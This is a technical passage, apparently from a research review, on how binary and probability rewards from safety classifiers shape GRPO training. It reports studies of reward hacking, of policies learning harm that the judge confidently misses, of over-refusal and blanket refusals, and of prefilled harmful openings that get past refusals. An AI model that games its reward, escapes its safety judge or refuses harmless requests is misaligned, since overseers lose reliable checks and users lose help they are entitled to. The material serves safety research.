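Training on the squeezed reward raised ground-truth quality significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models improved quality faster than training on the ground truth. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in ground truth. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the ground-truth gain. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues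 built to show the effect. With longer training, the less accurate models lost their advantage because ground-truth quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell through reward hacking.

Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that scores one excellent response far above the rest is useful only if the policy sometimes gives that response. In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues paired public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with policies of up to 3 billion, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the rise did not carry over to ground truth. Developers therefore have to measure a guard's variance on responses from the policy they are training, and repeat the measurement as the policy improves, because the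 variance will change.

The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, whereas in practice training estimates gradients from a few sampled responses and takes finite steps. The results comparing reward models also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response, but the V^(−1/3) limit covers ordinary language models. None of the experiments used a safety classifier, but the theory should apply to one because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. The theory does not apply to best-of-N sampling with a single score, where only the ranking of responses matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

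### Working through GRPO

GRPO estimates the mean reward from its group of G responses and also divides by the group's standard deviation. If μ is the group mean and σ the standard deviation, the advantage of response i, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

With a binary reward, if a group's responses all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Software adds a small constant to σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, to avoid dividing by zero. If each of the G responses independently passes with probability q, the chance that they all pass or all fail is q^G + (1 − q)^G.

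| Safe rate q | No signal with 8 responses | No signal with 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 53% |

Larger groups help, but at a safe rate of 0.99 a developer needs 69 responses per prompt for an even chance of seeing one failure. The table assumes that every prompt has the same safe rate. In practice, some prompts nearly always get safe responses and others often get unsafe ones. For a given average safe rate, this variation makes it more common for every response in a group to get the same score. In the extreme case, if 98% of prompts always get safe responses and the other 2% never do, no group provides a training signal.

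If one response in a group of eight fails, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation σ is 0.331. Each of the seven safe responses gets an advantage of 0.38, and the failure gets −2.65. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula for binary scores, in which the update is σ times the difference between the average ∇log π of the passing responses and that of the failing ones. A single failure in eight gives a weight of 0.33, about two thirds of the maximum of 0.5 for an even split. So a nearly solved prompt usually produces no update and occasionally produces a large one.

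When nearly every response passes, the updates are only as reliable as the classifier's few failing verdicts. If the classifier rates 99% of responses safe but wrongly flags one in 200, half of the failures are false alarms. Each false alarm produces the same large update as a real failure.

### How normalization turns a flat score into noise

With a binary reward, dividing by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, does little harm. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, proves that in groups of eight, σ stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant whenever the responses don't all get the same reward.

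A continuous score has no such limit. Suppose that seven responses score 0.999 and one scores 0.998. The mean is 0.998875, the standard deviation is 0.000331, and the advantages are again 0.38 and −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the thousandfold difference in scale between this group and the binary one, so a score difference that may mean nothing produces a full-sized update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference.

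The small constant in the denominator determines how small the score differences must be before the advantages shrink toward zero instead of amplifying noise. If the constant is 0.0001, it shrinks the advantages in this example by about a quarter. If the gap between the scores were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the same constant would shrink them by about three quarters. Rounding can also widen a tiny gap. In bfloat16, a score of 0.9981 rounds to 1 and a score of 0.9980 rounds to about 0.996. Normalization would then produce clearly different advantages for the two responses, mostly because of rounding.

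Such updates point the wrong way more often when the classifier's errors are large relative to the real differences between responses. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the observed reward as the true reward plus random error and works out when an advantage has the correct sign. Suppose we apply that model to a group of eight responses, one of which has a true reward one standard deviation from the group mean. If the errors are as large as the true spread, that response's advantage has the wrong sign about 14% of the time. If they are ten times larger, the figure is 46%, which is close to chance. Normalization does not cause these sign errors, but it stops the update from shrinking when they become common.

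Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, σ. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), dividing by σ gives larger advantages to prompts with consistent rewards, which can make training more stable but biases it by difficulty. Without the division, a group with nearly equal scores produces an update near zero. This is safer than a noisy update, but the policy still learns almost nothing from the group. Multiplying every reward by a large number doesn't solve this either. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and found that the trends did not change. They note that scaling up a weak gradient also scales up its sampling error.

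Normalization has done uneven damage in practice. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* rewarded recommendations by the fraction of people who had chosen them, and with normalization a single vote out of 40 could count as much as a unanimous choice. One training run with Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. But a different model trained normally once the developers controlled response length, and normalization helped it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that normalization made almost no difference with groups of two and slightly worsened the result on one benchmark with groups of four. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a reasonable compromise because the small score differences in one nearly flat group then stay small, but it doesn't help if every group in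 the batch is nearly flat.

### Throwing away uniform groups

All the responses in a group often get the same score, even when the reward is an exact check of a mathematical answer. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with eight responses per problem. Overall, 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with no variance in score, and the share rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% near the end. The KL penalty still acted in those steps, so it pulls the policy back toward the starting model when the reward gives no signal.

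DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses all get the same score and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The Qwen team applied the same idea once, by filtering prompts before training. Resampling keeps each update large, but generating the discarded responses takes compute. With eight responses per prompt, finding one mixed group takes 6.7 attempts on average at a safe rate of 0.98, and 13 at 0.99.

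*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how many responses three methods needed to reach a target accuracy on mathematics problems. The first is ordinary GRPO. The second is the paper's version of DAPO, which sampled three times as many prompts as it needed. The third is the paper's own method, Pilot-Commit, which first draws a quarter to a half of the responses for each prompt, then draws the rest only for prompts where between 12.5% and 75% of the first batch were correct. The table gives the number of responses in millions.

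| Model size and responses per prompt | GRPO | DAPO | Pilot-Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 128 | 15.97 | 42.02 | 10.57 |
| 4 billion, 64 | 2.50 | never reached | 1.66 |
| 8 billion, 64 | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.04 |
| 14 billion, 64 | 4.10 | 4.92 | 2.15 |
| 14 billion, 16 | 0.52 | never reached | 0.51 |

DAPO needed more responses than GRPO in every comparison. It can still take fewer training steps, but the step count excludes the responses it discards. Pilot-Commit was more efficient than GRPO with large groups, but with 16 responses per prompt the advantage disappeared for two of the four models.

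Filtering also can't create signal, even with better budgeting; it can only find signal that already exists. *Stable-MM-R1* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that both its GRPO and DAPO baselines often deteriorated after about 250 steps, so removing uniform groups did not keep training stable. With a safety classifier, a filter discards uniformly "safe" groups whether all the responses are harmless or the classifier missed the harm in all of them.

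### Giving partial credit

A developer can make mixed groups more common by grading responses more finely, instead of searching for them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, recommends this when rewards are binary. If one wrong answer is closer to correct than another, a graded reward can give them different scores, while a binary reward would give both zero.

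The policy may learn to earn partial credit without completing the task. Verma trained a search agent with a reward for overlap between its answer and the correct one. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. With a safety classifier, the most convenient partial credit is the classifier's probability, but a saturated classifier provides hardly any gradation.

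Partial credit can also make training stall. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find its way through mazes. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for going to an easily reached safe square and 0 for an error. Under both GRPO and a related method, the network learned within a few updates to go to the safe square every time instead of the goal. With the related method, any partial reward of 0.3 or more caused this collapse, while 0.1 was too little to teach the network to use the safe square at all. They proved that as one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the combined probability of all the others, so once the network almost always chose the safe square, it had little chance of learning to do anything else.

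Their remedy is to maximize logarithms of probabilities. If P(success) and P(error) are the chances of those outcomes and c is the partial reward, the objective is

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm makes a rare success count for more, which keeps the exact gradient from vanishing when the policy always falls back. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the fallback was to admit not knowing the answer, the results were compared with those from a binary reward. The most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. But the practical algorithm works from sampled responses, so if every response in a group falls back, all the weights are equal and the update is exactly zero. The method has to sample a rare success before it can give it more weight.

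### Restarting from a failed beginning

If failures are too rare to sample from the prompt, training can start partway through a response, at a point where they are common. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They sampled 128 answers to each of about 7,500 mathematics problems and selected the 2,147 problems with 121 to 127 correct answers. For each, they cut off a wrong answer at various points and chose the cut from which the model reached the correct answer closest to half the time. They then trained the model to continue from that point.

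Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems with each answer started from the beginning gave 40.7%, so the problems were still useful for training, but ordinary sampling gained little from them. Training on the same number of new, medium-difficulty problems gave a similar result, 44.0%. Cutting each wrong answer in half gave 44.3%, which suggests that the cut point doesn't need to be chosen precisely.

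The trained models recovered better from mistaken beginnings but benefited slightly less from correct ones, apparently because they had become quicker to abandon a line of reasoning. The method also needs at least one recorded failure on a problem, so it could not use the 2,455 problems that the model had solved in all 128 attempts. In safety training, the classifier would identify the failures, so the method could teach a policy to recover from harmful beginnings that the classifier flags, but not from those it confidently scores as safe.

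### Telling a finished run from a collapsed one

A reward curve may level off because the policy has learned what it can, or because training has run out of mixed groups. Verma advises logging the share of uniform groups from the first step and counting all-pass and all-fail groups separately. The loss is a poor guide because a KL penalty can keep it changing after the reward stops contributing.

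Two of Verma's runs show why the counts matter. In one, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not solve the task, so no group was mixed. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model working on competition mathematics got a reward of zero in about 70% of its steps. Verma had already drafted the order to stop this run when he looked at the remaining steps. Their average reward was 0.48, and the model was steadily learning despite the high share of uniform groups.

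His rule for a flattened run is that mostly uniform groups indicate collapse, while groups that still vary near a high average indicate that the model has finished learning. The rule works less well for safety training, where the goal is a pass rate close to 100%. If 99% of responses pass, 92% of groups of eight will be uniform even if the policy has learned everything the developer wanted. Separating all-pass from all-fail groups removes some of the ambiguity, but an all-pass group looks the same whether the policy has become safe or has learned to get past the classifier. To distinguish these two cases, a developer needs a judgment that the training did not use, such as human labels on a sample of the passing responses.

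### Why later tokens may get no signal

Rewards can also vary between responses without giving any information about most of their tokens. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses how the training signal is spread over a response's tokens. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. The contribution of token t to the gradient is the covariance between h_t and ∇log π for that token, averaged over the text that might come before it. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero.

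Suppose a policy begins with "Sure" 10% of the time and with a refusal otherwise. Refusals are never harmful, and half of the responses that begin with "Sure" turn out harmful because of a later choice. The variance of harm is 0.0475. The first token accounts for 0.0225 of it and the later choice for 0.025, so both get a signal. If every response beginning with "Sure" were harmful, the first token would account for all of the variance and later tokens would contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the "harm horizon" and proves that the tokens' contributions to the variance always add up to the total.

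This could explain an earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. It would also explain why an attacker can often get past a model's refusals by writing the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the model continue, since the model has had little training in abandoning a harmful answer once it has begun.

The mathematics is sound, but Young's conclusion that standard training cannot produce deeper safety is too strong. The theorem concerns the average gradient. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so later tokens are still updated in each sample, and these updates cancel only on average. A language model also uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the first token can change what the model writes later. Young acknowledges that the result describes where training applies pressure, not necessarily where behaviour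 changes. The paper has no experiments showing how much this matters.

Harm here also means harm as the reward measures it, which can differ from the actual harm. In the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner, the actual harm comes late in the response, when it lists the public records. If the opening paragraph on respecting her privacy already settles the guard's verdict, the advice that follows gets no signal, even though changing it would make the response safe.

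Young proposes an extra penalty to reach those later tokens. During training, the model continues from harmful beginnings, and the penalty applies whenever it fails to produce a word that signals a change of course, such as "Sorry". Past the harm horizon, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of such a word. If the original model would produce one 1% of the time, adding 4 raises that to about 36%. Like restarting from failed answers, this trains the model in situations that ordinary sampling seldom reaches, and it doesn't need the classifier's scores to differ. But it rewards the words of a refusal, so a model could learn to say "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful answer.

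## What does a model learn when "safe" is all that is rewarded?

The model usually learns to refuse. When every safe response earns the same reward, the reward does not favour a useful safe answer over a useless one, so the model drifts toward whichever safe behaviour is easiest to learn. This can happen even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

### How a tie becomes a blanket refusal

In the hypothetical case of the man looking for his former partner, the refusal that points him to a counselling service and the curt "I can't help with that" are both safe, so a correct binary reward gives each of them 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states that, in general, every policy that produces only valid outputs gets the maximum expected reward, whether it varies its outputs or always repeats the same one.

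Suppose the policy starts by giving the curt refusal 30% of the time, the counselling response 10% and harmful advice 60%, and has one adjustable logit for each. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a response's logit is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where π(y) is the response's probability, r(y) is its reward (1 if safe, 0 if harmful) and r̄ is the mean reward, initially 0.4. The gradient is 0.18 for the curt refusal and 0.06 for the counselling response. Both earn the same reward, but the policy samples the curt refusal three times as often, so its logit rises three times as fast. The table compares the result of following this gradient until 99% of responses are safe with the best policy under a KL penalty that allows the same safety rate.

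| Response | Start | Reward gradient alone | Optimum with a KL penalty (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 30% | 95% | 74% |
| Counselling response | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| Harmful advice | 60% | 1% | 1% |

Training on the gradient alone leaves the useful response rarer than before. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to maximizing expected reward itself, and a KL penalty counteracts it without removing that cause.

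Under the penalty, the optimal model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the ratio of curt refusals to useful ones stays at three to one. As β shrinks, the optimal model approaches the starting model with its invalid outputs removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. But a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes the network toward a few easy outputs.

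Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. An output is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it writes the last. The easiest way to pass is to repeat one token. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone, although the six valid sequences that mix tokens hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability. The verifier judges every sequence correctly, so its errors can't have caused this loss of diversity. Dymetman presents the extension to large models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

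Refusals have a similar advantage. The same refusal is a safe reply to almost any prompt, so a model can learn it once and reuse it, while a useful safe answer has to fit each request.

### Qwen's guard-only training

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* provides the clearest measurement. The Qwen team used only harmful prompts to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can either answer directly or write out its thinking first. The guard-only reward was the binary one described earlier, which requires a "safe" verdict on both the thinking and the answer, so a "controversial" label received no reward. The team removed prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, leaving 6,700 prompts for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with thinking.

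The team expected that this reward might teach the model to refuse everything, so they also designed a hybrid. It uses a helpfulness score H from a separate reward model:

- if the thinking or the answer is unsafe, r = min(−10, H)
- if the answer is a refusal, r = min(−5, H)
- otherwise, r = H

The team used two separate judges so that the model wouldn't be graded by the guard used to train it. Qwen3-235B is a large general-purpose language model, and WildGuard is a guard model that also detects refusals. The table gives the results for direct answers.

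| Model | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With thinking turned on, the refusal rates were 95.2% for the guard-only reward and 6.2% for the hybrid.

Most of these refusals were reasonable, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt and no others would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. But if the guard-only model's 96.6% rate covers the whole set, it refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%. The change had little effect on standard benchmark scores. The score for direct answers on a mathematics competition went from 19.1 to 19.5, and the win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from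 9.5% to 8.5%.

The hybrid reward fixed the refusals, but estimates of how safe it left the model depend on the judge. WildGuard rated 1.9% of the responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. Some of this gap is a difference in standards, since Qwen3-235B was already the stricter judge before training. But training also reduced the unsafe responses by about 95% by WildGuard's count and only 74% by Qwen3-235B's. One explanation, which the next section examines, is that WildGuard misses some of the same kinds of unsafe responses as the guard used in training, and the policy learned to produce them. Another is that the hybrid model may give partial answers to harmful requests, which the two judges grade by different rules. The judges differed little on the guard-only model because nearly all its responses were refusals.

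The hybrid formula also penalizes refusals of requests that the model should refuse. A polite refusal of a plainly criminal request can receive at most −5, while an answer that the guard does not flag receives its full helpfulness score. The 5.3% refusal rate on a mostly harmful test set is therefore a success only if the other answers really are safe.

### Over-refusal with images

A reward that uses the correct label can also produce over-refusal. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended on the true risk label and on whether the response contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

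| True label | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This reward punishes needless refusals, but not enough. For a question that is either risky or harmless, refusing earns a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model assigns a probability above one third to the question being risky. In the training set without ambiguous examples, 36% of the questions were risky, so even a model that didn't use the pictures would earn more reward by always refusing than by always answering.

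Any answer to a harmless question also earns the same reward, 1.5, whether or not it is correct. Small terms added for other reasons then determine which answer scores higher. Yao and colleagues subtracted 0.01 per word to discourage rambling, so a careful answer of 100 words scored 0.9 less than a careless one of ten.

They tested two richer rewards. The first added credit for using words from a reference answer. The second also gave credit for naming things visible in the image, checked against a keyword list, and penalized words found in neither the reference nor the list. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response was reward hacking, which included needless refusals, stock phrases and irrelevant answers. The table shows the share of responses judged to be reward hacking on test questions with clear labels.

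| Model size | Label and refusal only | Plus reference words | Plus image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but with the simplest reward, the judge still preferred the answer the 32-billion-parameter model gave before training 54.9% of the time. Adding ambiguous questions raised the smallest model's rate from 42.6% to 48.1%.

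Rewarding the content of answers helped at every size. Rewarding image keywords made things worse again, because a model can earn the reward by listing objects without using them to answer the question. Yao and colleagues call this evidence hacking, which also includes inventing visual details. In a separate chart-reading task, they replaced the keyword check with a judgment by Qwen3-VL-235B, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That comparison changed both the task and the checker, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

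A final stress test gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, gave 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and subtracted a point for everything else. Hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, a related method that compares each response with the average of the others. RLOO made the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to harmless questions worse in 86.1% of cases. Because this reward favors template collapse by design, the test measures how readily different algorithms collapse, not how often a real guard would cause it.

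None of these rewards came from a saturated classifier. They show that correct labels don't prevent over-refusal, and that a penalty for needless refusals has to be large enough to affect what the model does when it is unsure.

### Earlier failures came from errors in the reward

Two older papers, both from 2021, describe similar damage with a different cause. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al.) tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic and found that the detoxified models became worse at predicting text in African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. It traced this to toxicity datasets in which such language appears disproportionately in examples labelled toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al.) found a similar loss. It also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with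 the classifier about the texts it still scored as toxic.

In these studies the classifier was wrong about harmless text, and better labels would have reduced the damage. Guard developers now try to break such associations. The Qwen team, for example, paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. But *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reports that safety training still often makes models refuse harmless prompts. Researchers now measure this with sets of harmless requests that look unsafe.

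The other line concerns overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized against those, and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

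- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets the gold score's initial rise and β sets its later decline (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

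According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, show the same decline. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but with diminishing returns. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained directly on preferences overoptimizes less than a 1-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

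Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out that with M preference comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Their experiments, which selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, fitted this well from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Extra data therefore adds little, since under a pure √(log M) law that 500-fold increase raises the gain by only about 40%.

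Overoptimization of this kind requires a reward model that makes mistakes for the optimizer to exploit, but a model can learn blanket refusal even when the reward model makes none. The guard-only reward in Qwen's experiment could correctly score every refusal as safe, and more training data for the guard would not have made the model more useful.

### Saturation or missing helpfulness?

Most of the over-refusal seems to come from leaving helpfulness out of the reward. Even a perfect, finely graded measure of harm would give the curt refusal and the counselling response nearly the same score, because neither is harmful. The curt refusal might even score higher, since a response that contains almost nothing carries the least risk. Kim and Kumar's safety reward was graded (1 minus the highest harm score in any category), but they still mixed in harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward to prevent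 a collapse into strict refusals.

The remedies that work add information about helpfulness. In Qwen's hybrid reward, the guard's verdict was still a hard label, yet refusals fell to 5.3%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of adding helpfulness information, because the helpfulness score also made the total reward graded and the formula penalized refusals directly. But it shows that over-refusal can be reduced while the safety verdict remains coarse.

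OpenAI's approach makes the same point with a simpler formula. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. If s is 1 for both refusals in the opening example, and h is 0.1 for the curt one and 0.7 for the other, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.7. The tie is gone even though the safety score is saturated. (The same product gives a harmful answer its full helpfulness score if the safety model confidently misses the harm.)

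Yuan and colleagues compared this training with refusal training on otherwise matched models. On malicious prompts, the new model's safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, and safety was similar. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new training also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning, so the reward formula may not account for all of the improvement.

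How helpfulness is rewarded also matters. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) got a better balance between safety and refusals with separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts than with one preference reward for all prompts. Prompts that ask for ordinary help may not be essential, though. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), which trains a second model to give feedback on safety, used none during reinforcement learning and lost little helpfulness. In the same study, reinforcement learning of a single model reduced over-refusal from 25.7% to 8.6%, so safety training does not have to increase over-refusal.

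Saturation plays a smaller part in the damage, mainly by making it permanent. Once nearly every response passes, training stalls and the policy keeps refusing every request. A less saturated score would still distinguish some responses, but only by estimated harm. If a developer adds a separate helpfulness reward, a safety score that is flat among harmless responses can even help, because helpfulness then determines which of them gets the highest total reward.

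## Does training push harm to where the classifier is confidently wrong?

It can, and the form of the reward seems to matter. Lee and colleagues trained a language model against one safety judge, using two forms of reward. Harmful responses that the judge confidently passed became rarer when the reward was the judge's probability. They became more common when the reward was pass or fail, set by a threshold on that probability, even though the model became safer overall. The pass/fail result comes from only two training runs.

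### The experiment

Jev, the judge in this experiment, returns a probability p that a response is harmful. Its confidence is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Developers often use a cheap judge like this for the cases where it is confident and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive one. Before training, Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at the lowest value for which Jev was right about at least 95% of the confident cases in a human-labelled sample. That value was 0.93, so a confident miss is a harmful response that Jev gives a p of about 0.07 or less and that is therefore never sent to the stronger judge.

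The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so each run produced 76,800 responses. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the pool, and the rest were borderline or ordinary. On harmful prompts, the reward was either 1 − p or a binary version of it with a threshold of 0.5. On all other prompts, both versions rewarded the model for not refusing. The team ran each condition with two random seeds but tried the binary reward only on Llama.

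Jev's own scores can't show which harmful responses it missed, so two other judges scored the responses without affecting the reward. The main reference was Qwen3Guard, counting only its "unsafe" label as harmful, and the second was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without outside judges, many errors can go uncounted. In a system studied in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a verifier decided which of a cheap model's answers to accept, and the error rate computed through the verifier stayed at 3% while the true error rate reached 32%.

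### Share and amount of passed harm

Lee and colleagues track two quantities on harmful prompts. The share of passed harm is the fraction of harmful responses that are confident misses. The amount of passed harm is the fraction of all responses that are confident misses. They are related by

amount = share × fraction of responses that are harmful

The share can therefore rise while the amount falls. The table shows two invented outcomes for a model that writes 1,000 responses to harmful prompts early in training and 1,000 later.

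| | Harmful responses | Confident misses | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Later, concentration | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Later, escape | 80 | 25 | 31% | 2.5% |

In both outcomes, the share of remaining harm that the judge misses roughly triples while total harm falls. With concentration, training reduces all kinds of harm, but the harm that the judge detects falls faster, so missed harm makes up more of what remains. With escape, the model produces more of the harm that the judge misses than it did before training. A developer would see escape in both cases from the share alone, and progress in both from total harm alone.

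The study compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. It counts a change as significant if a 95% interval from resampling the prompts excludes zero.

### What the binary cut changed

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward: four main runs, four that added a reward for helpfulness, and three on Llama with weaker or stronger optimization. The number of harmful responses that Jev passed fell in all eleven runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, significantly in seven, and in ten runs by gpt-oss's labels. These responses usually became a larger share of all harmful responses, so training typically concentrated the remaining harm where Jev missed it.

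The amount rose significantly in both runs under the binary reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The table compares these runs with the main probability runs on Llama, using Qwen3Guard's labels.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share of passed harm | Amount of passed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
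| Binary, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Binary, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The share rose in all four runs, and by about the same amount in both runs of the second pair. The rewards differed mainly in how much they reduced the total number of harmful responses. The probability reward cut the total by about 70%, which more than offset the rising share. The binary reward cut it by 4% and 36%, too little to offset the rise.

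One reason is that the binary reward gave the model less to learn from. In 92% of the groups of responses to harmful prompts, all eight rewards were equal, so the group provided no signal. When the reward was the probability, this happened in 70–75% of the groups. About 13 of the 32 prompts in each step were harmful, so each step had roughly one informative group under the binary reward and three or four under the probability.

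In the groups that carried a signal early in training, the standard deviation of the reward was about 0.41 with the binary reward and 0.06 with the probability reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that binary rewards give sparse but oversized signals. "Oversized" is doubtful, because their training divided each group's rewards by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in size.

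That division may explain why the probability reward reduced confident misses at all. Suppose that seven responses to a prompt are refusals that score 0.999 safe, and the eighth is a confident miss that scores 0.95. The binary reward gives all eight a 1, so the model learns nothing from them. With the probability reward, the confident miss is the only response below average and gets an advantage of about −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. Normalization helps here because the small difference it amplifies correctly ranks the miss below the refusals, but it can also turn noise into full-sized updates.

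This works only if the judge tends to score missed harm slightly lower than safe text, as Jev apparently does. On a human-labelled test set, raising the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut confident misses from 30 to about five, so about 25 of them had a p between roughly 0.01 and 0.07. Many harmless responses also fell in that range, and the higher threshold would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge. The study did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a more saturated judge would give less protection even if developers used its probability.

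Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on the probability from WildGuard, which needed a threshold of 0.99 to reach the same 95% accuracy. The amount of passed harm stayed flat by Qwen3Guard's labels but rose in both runs by gpt-oss's labels, significantly in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%. A probability reward therefore doesn't rule out escape. The result can't show that saturation was the cause, because WildGuard differs from Jev in more than its confidence.

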